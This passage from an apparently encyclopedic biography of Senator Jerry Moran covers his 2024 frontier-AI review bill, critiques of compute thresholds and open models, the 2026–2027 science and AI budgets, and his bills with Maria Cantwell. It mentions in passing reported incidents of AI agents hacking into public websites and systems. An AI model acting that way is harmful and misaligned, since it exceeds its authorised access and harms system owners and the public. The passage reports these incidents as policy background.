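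The bill may have been too permissive to achieve its purpose. It set no waiting period, so a company could apparently have given notice and released its model the next day, while the review was still under way. The secretary of commerce had the power to set timelines and might have used it to close this gap. Otherwise, a later ban could have made a company cut off its online service, but it could not have recalled an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The deadline created another problem. A later plan for compulsory CAISI testing would let developers go ahead if the agency ran out of time, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. Unlike that plan, Romney's bill included a power to ban, but an office that could not finish its reviews would rarely have been able to use it.

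The bill lapsed too quickly to attract much detailed criticism. Critics of similar proposals had already raised three objections that apply to it, about licensing, open models and the use of computing power as a threshold.

At a Senate hearing in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing AI models. Critics said that licensing would protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams, from smaller competitors. The bill's sponsors responded by requiring no license and covering only the largest models. In 2024, training one with 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $100 million in computing power, which very few startups could afford. But the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further for their own purposes) as a developer. A small company that adapted a large open model and sold the result would have had to run the full evaluation.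 The sponsors could have fixed this by exempting minor changes.

Open models posed a harder problem because people who download one can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. A strict office might therefore have banned every open model with dangerous knowledge, however carefully trained, while a lenient one might have relied on safeguards that would not last. The bill gave no guidance on this and dropped the framework's tiers, which would have let the office approve a limited release instead of an open one. Defenders of open models argue that these models help researchers and small companies and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. In July 2024, another Commerce Department agency had recommended monitoring the risks of open models but not yet restricting them. The case for some check before release is still strong, because developers cannot recall an open model once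 they have released it.

Critics object that compute thresholds measure the size of a model's training, not the danger it poses. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave this as a reason for vetoing a state AI safety bill in September 2024. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Supporters reply that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and that a threshold spares thousands of small developers from testing. A threshold works as a first filter, as long as someone can adjust it. Under the federal bill, the Commerce Department would have recommended changes every two years, but only Congress could have made them.

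A week after Romney introduced the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open model that rivaled leading American models on many tests. Based on DeepSeek's published figures, training it took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

### After the bill lapsed

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which had no time to act on it. Moran was the only one of the bill's five sponsors on the committee. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after the introduction, and the bill died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Even the Center for AI Policy had acknowledged that the bill came too late to pass. Romney had presented it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

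Romney retired on the day the bill lapsed, which left Moran as its only Republican sponsor. Republicans now controlled the Senate, so Moran was the obvious person to reintroduce it. There is no sign that he or anyone else did so in 2025 or 2026.

Other members took up parts of the idea. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Moran's partner on the BOTS Act, introduced a bill to create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI for risks including loss of control. The bill placed the program in the Energy Department, one of the four options in the 2024 framework. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later they were pressing Senate leaders for a vote, citing incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. Solender also described a "kill switch" bill by Ted Lieu and Rep.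 Nathaniel Moran, who is easy to confuse with Jerry Moran because Lieu also sponsored the House version of Jerry Moran's 2023 bill.

In July 2026, a bipartisan House group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies on outside audits, published information and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Senate negotiators returned to the idea of letting the government ban unsafe models. Their draft, described that September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also preempt state AI laws. S. 5616, unlike Moran's privacy bill, would not have preempted state laws. With Trump opposed to regulation, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little agreement on any of these plans.

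In a May 2026 letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the government to award contracts only to AI companies that had completed an evaluation before release and received approval. This would not require a general power to ban models. It would use federal purchasing power, as Moran's 2023 bill did, to get the kind of safety check he had cosponsored in 2024. Companies that did not want federal contracts could still ignore the requirement.

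## Science budgets and AI bills as a subcommittee chairman, 2025–2026

When Republicans regained the Senate majority in January 2025, Moran became chairman of the Veterans' Affairs Committee and returned as chairman of the CJS subcommittee. He also took over the Commerce subcommittee on Aviation, Space and Innovation. *Committee Assignments*, from his Senate office, also lists seats on the Agriculture, Indian Affairs and Intelligence committees.

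Moran's posts overlapped most on NASA, because he now led the subcommittees responsible for its laws and its budget. He didn't have similar control over AI law, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the full Commerce Committee, led that work himself.

Moran had led the aviation subcommittee for only a few weeks when, on January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet from Wichita collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. Moran had lobbied for the nonstop route, which was about a year old. He held a hearing on the collision in March and cosponsored a bill requiring more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots where other aircraft are nearby. The Senate passed it that December, but in February 2026 it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. In September 2026 a Senate committee approved another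 of his bills, aimed at preventing ground accidents at airports, according to Capitol Releases, an archive of senators' press releases.

### The 2026 spending bill

In his budget for fiscal year 2026, President Trump asked Congress to cut NASA by about a quarter and the National Science Foundation by 57 percent. NIST would have lost about $325 million, more than a quarter of its funding. Congress does not have to follow a president's budget, and Moran departed from most of this one. The draft he brought to the full Appropriations Committee on July 10, 2025 kept NASA and the foundation close to their existing levels.

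Space Foundation's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Markup* (2025) reports that Moran focused on the National Weather Service and the Artemis program, which is meant to land Americans on the Moon before China does. He added $10 million for the weather service and a requirement that it meet its legally mandated staffing level, without objection. The committee rejected an amendment by Jeanne Shaheen, who had written the 2019 bill with him, to reverse the administration's cancellation of National Science Foundation projects. That vote limited what the bill could do for researchers, because even if Congress gives the foundation $9 billion, scientists whose grants the administration has canceled may receive none of it.

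The meeting then broke down over the FBI's headquarters. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the subcommittee's ranking member, won an amendment to stop the administration from moving the headquarters anywhere except Greenbelt, in his state. The administration wanted to use the Ronald Reagan Building in Washington. Republicans switched their votes on the whole bill to no, and Susan Collins of Maine, the committee's chair, called a recess. A week later the committee removed Van Hollen's provision and approved the bill 19 to 10, compared with 30 to 1 for Moran's first CJS bill.

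Moran had argued that passing the bill would help Congress avoid another stopgap. But Congress missed the October 1 deadline, and much of the government shut down for 43 days. Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on the CJS bill and two others. The House passed the package in January 2026 by 397 votes to 28, and the Senate followed on January 15 by 82 to 15. Trump signed it later that month.

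The table gives the sums in billions of dollars. The Senate draft's figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2025), and the final figures come from the committee's *Congress Approves FY 2026 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2026).

| Agency | 2025 law | White House request for 2026 | Senate draft, July 2025 | Final 2026 law |
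|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 24.8 | 18.8 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| National Science Foundation | 9.1 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 8.75 |
| NIST | 1.16 | about 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.85 |

The Senate draft is the best guide to what Moran wanted, although he had to stay within the full committee's total and win Democratic votes. The final law was a compromise with the House. His draft probably mattered most for the National Science Foundation, because House appropriators had proposed only $7 billion and the final amount was much closer to his. He had less to win on NASA, since the House had also rejected the president's cuts. Moran should not be credited with saving the science agencies, because the 397 to 28 vote suggests that very few members of either party were prepared to fight for the White House's request, even though they were voting on three bills at once.

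NIST's total rose by about 60 percent, but some of the increase was probably earmarks, so NIST's own research gained less than the total suggests. Congress often uses NIST's accounts to pay for buildings and equipment at universities, and the 2025 law, a year-long extension of earlier funding, contained no earmarks. Despite Moran's old criticism of earmarks, his Senate website now directs people to information on requesting them, under their official name, congressionally directed spending.

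His office pointed out in its statement, *PASSED*, that the CJS bill cut spending by nearly $500 million from the year before. That is about 0.6 percent of a $78 billion bill. The bill also funded NASA, the National Science Foundation and NIST for the year. They therefore already had their money when part of the government shut down again at the end of January 2026 because Congress had not finished six other spending bills.

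### Money for AI testing and chip controls

The 2026 law also set aside money for AI within NIST. In an April 2026 letter to House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations put the amount at $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, the NIST office that tests frontier models. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, MacKenzie describes the funding as "up to" $55 million, so that figure may be a ceiling rather than a guarantee.

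Ten million dollars is very little for CAISI's job. It is about half a percent of NIST's total and a fifth of what S. 5616, the bill Moran cosponsored in 2024, would have authorized for a new review office. Congress had already allowed up to $10 million for the same office in 2024, when models were much weaker and there were fewer of them to test. A leading AI company can spend more than that on computing in a day. Moran shares responsibility for the amount with the House appropriators who negotiated it with him, but he was one of the few people in Congress well placed to ask for more.

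Congress had also never established CAISI in law, so a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but not guarantee its budget.

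Another $30 million went to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and software that they could not otherwise afford. Without this kind of help for university scientists, only AI companies would be able to study large models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, got $235 million, about a quarter more than the year before. Its work includes keeping advanced AI chips from reaching China illegally, and MacKenzie noted reports that earlier underfunding had contributed to widespread chip smuggling. Moran had proposed $211 million in his July draft, so roughly half the increase came from later negotiations.

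### The unfinished 2027 bill

For fiscal year 2027, Trump again requested $18.8 billion for NASA, and appropriators in both chambers again refused. The House committee approved its CJS bill 32 to 28 on May 13, 2026. Democrats objected mainly to its provisions on the Commerce and Justice departments.

The Senate was slower, and its Appropriations Committee published Moran's draft on November 12, nine days after the midterm elections, without voting on it. Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, reported that the committee had not scheduled a meeting to consider it. The draft is therefore only a proposal from Moran and his subcommittee.

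Within NASA's total, the draft provides $7.43 billion for science, compared with $6 billion in the House bill and $3.9 billion in the president's request. It also tries to save Mars Sample Return, an expensive plan to bring back rocks that a rover is collecting. NASA would have to treat the mission as a test of technology for sending people to Mars instead of as a standalone science project. This could help the mission survive, because the White House supports human exploration more than planetary science, but it could also put engineers' needs ahead of geologists'.

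The other sums, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, are more uneven. The National Science Foundation would get $8.8 billion, almost the same as in 2026. The export-control bureau would get $414.2 million, up 76 percent. NIST would fall to $1.1 billion from $1.85 billion. Changes in earmarks might explain part of the drop, but the figure is odd given the committee's promise to keep the country at the forefront of AI.

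The whole draft totals $81.1 billion, about $3 billion more than the 2026 law. Some of the increase is for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires. The House bill would spend $670 million less than the 2026 law, so the two chambers are much further apart on the total than on NASA.

The agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Stopgaps generally keep agencies at their existing funding, so the export-control bureau would have to wait for its increase, unless Congress made an exception, and NIST would avoid its cut for a while.

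### Two bills with Maria Cantwell

Moran's own AI bills in this period were about helping people use the technology. In early 2026 he and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's ranking member, introduced the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act and the NSF AI Education Act. The committee had approved earlier versions of both in 2024, but neither reached a Senate vote. LegisLetter's *Legislative Focus* lists the new bills as S. 3888 and S. 3957, again before the Commerce Committee.

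The small business bill would have the Commerce Department work with the Small Business Administration to write training courses and toolkits that show owners how to use AI for tasks such as bookkeeping, marketing, managing supplies and bidding for government contracts. Centers that already advise small firms would distribute the materials, including versions for rural and tribal communities and for advanced manufacturers. A shop owner in western Kansas, for instance, might learn at a local small business center how to use a chatbot to draft export paperwork and which mistakes to check for.

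The bill would also let the commerce secretary make grants to organizations that provide the training. At least a quarter of the money would go toward small businesses in rural or underserved places. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools*, Moran said AI had "tremendous potential to fill the gaps" in rural communities short of workers and resources.

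The case for the bill is reasonable but not overwhelming. Its sponsors cited a 2025 U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey in which 58 percent of small businesses said they used generative AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Firms are evidently adopting it quickly without a federal course. The sponsors' better argument is that many small firms lack the expertise to use it well, and one that relies on a chatbot's wrong answer about taxes can't easily absorb the cost.

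Two details of the bill could cause trouble. The department would have to update its materials only every two years, and advice about AI products goes out of date much faster. The bill would also let the department pay for grants with private donations. This would save public money, but the most likely donors include companies that sell AI, which would be paying for lessons in whether and how to use their own products. Congress could address this by requiring the department to disclose donors and give them no role in preparing the course material.

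The education bill would expand scholarships and professional training in AI through the National Science Foundation. *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster AI Education*, from Moran's office, describes undergraduate and graduate scholarships for the use of AI in agriculture, education and advanced manufacturing. The focus on agriculture and manufacturing suits Kansas. Moran's subcommittee would have to fund the scholarships, and with the foundation's budget roughly flat, that would probably mean less money for something else.

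### State AI laws and frontier models

In the Senate's one big vote on AI in 2025, Moran joined a 99 to 1 majority on July 1 to remove limits on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed the bill in May with a provision barring states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Cruz rewrote the provision for the Senate so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they kept such rules. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

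Moran does not seem to have explained his vote in public, and the vote is weak evidence of his views, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once it had lost. As a senator from a rural state, Moran had a particular reason to dislike putting broadband money at risk. But he does not object to preemption in general, since his consumer privacy bill would replace state rules with federal ones. That bill is compatible with his vote because Cruz's provision would have blocked state AI rules without any federal replacement.

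He also said little in public about frontier models in 2026, even though he had cosponsored a bill to let the government stop dangerous ones. When Senate leaders returned to that idea, the negotiators were Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Stan, their draft would legally require companies to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, and would let them go to federal court if the government blocked a release. Moran would have a vote on such a bill in the Commerce Committee, but Cruz canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess and was still seeking a bipartisan agreement in September.

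That month, warnings from inside the AI industry about the dangers of frontier models set off a public argument among Republicans. Roll Call reported that Trump called the issue a "hoax", Tillis disagreed with him, and Josh Hawley of Missouri promoted his own testing bill. Moran issued 25 press releases between August 12 and October 14, on subjects including cattle exports, rural hospitals and salt tariffs, but none mentioned AI in its title. Titles are a crude measure, and Moran, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, may have raised the subject in closed meetings. Still, he took no visible part in a debate that a Republican with his record might have influenced.

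### The 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of the Senate, taking Republican seats in Texas, Ohio, North Carolina and Iowa (Elliott (2026), in *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*). Moran was not on the ballot, but he will lose all three chairmanships when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

The parties settle committee posts around the start of each Congress. If Moran keeps his seats, he would normally become ranking member on Veterans' Affairs and the CJS subcommittee, as he was before 2025. Republican rules allow a senator six years as ranking member of a committee, and he has served four on Veterans' Affairs. Van Hollen is the natural candidate to chair the CJS subcommittee. If Congress passes another stopgap into February or March, Van Hollen or another Democrat would finish the 2027 bill, and Moran would negotiate over his own draft from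 the minority.

Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which should help the two AI bills she wrote with Moran because she could schedule votes on them. Her chairmanship would probably hurt his privacy bill. She has opposed overriding state AI laws with a weak federal standard, and her own past privacy proposals let individuals sue companies, which Moran's does not. She has also called for independent testing of AI models, which is closer to the aim of the 2024 bill Moran cosponsored than to the self-regulation favored by House Speaker Mike Johnson.

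Kansas next votes on Moran's seat in November 2028, when he will be 74.
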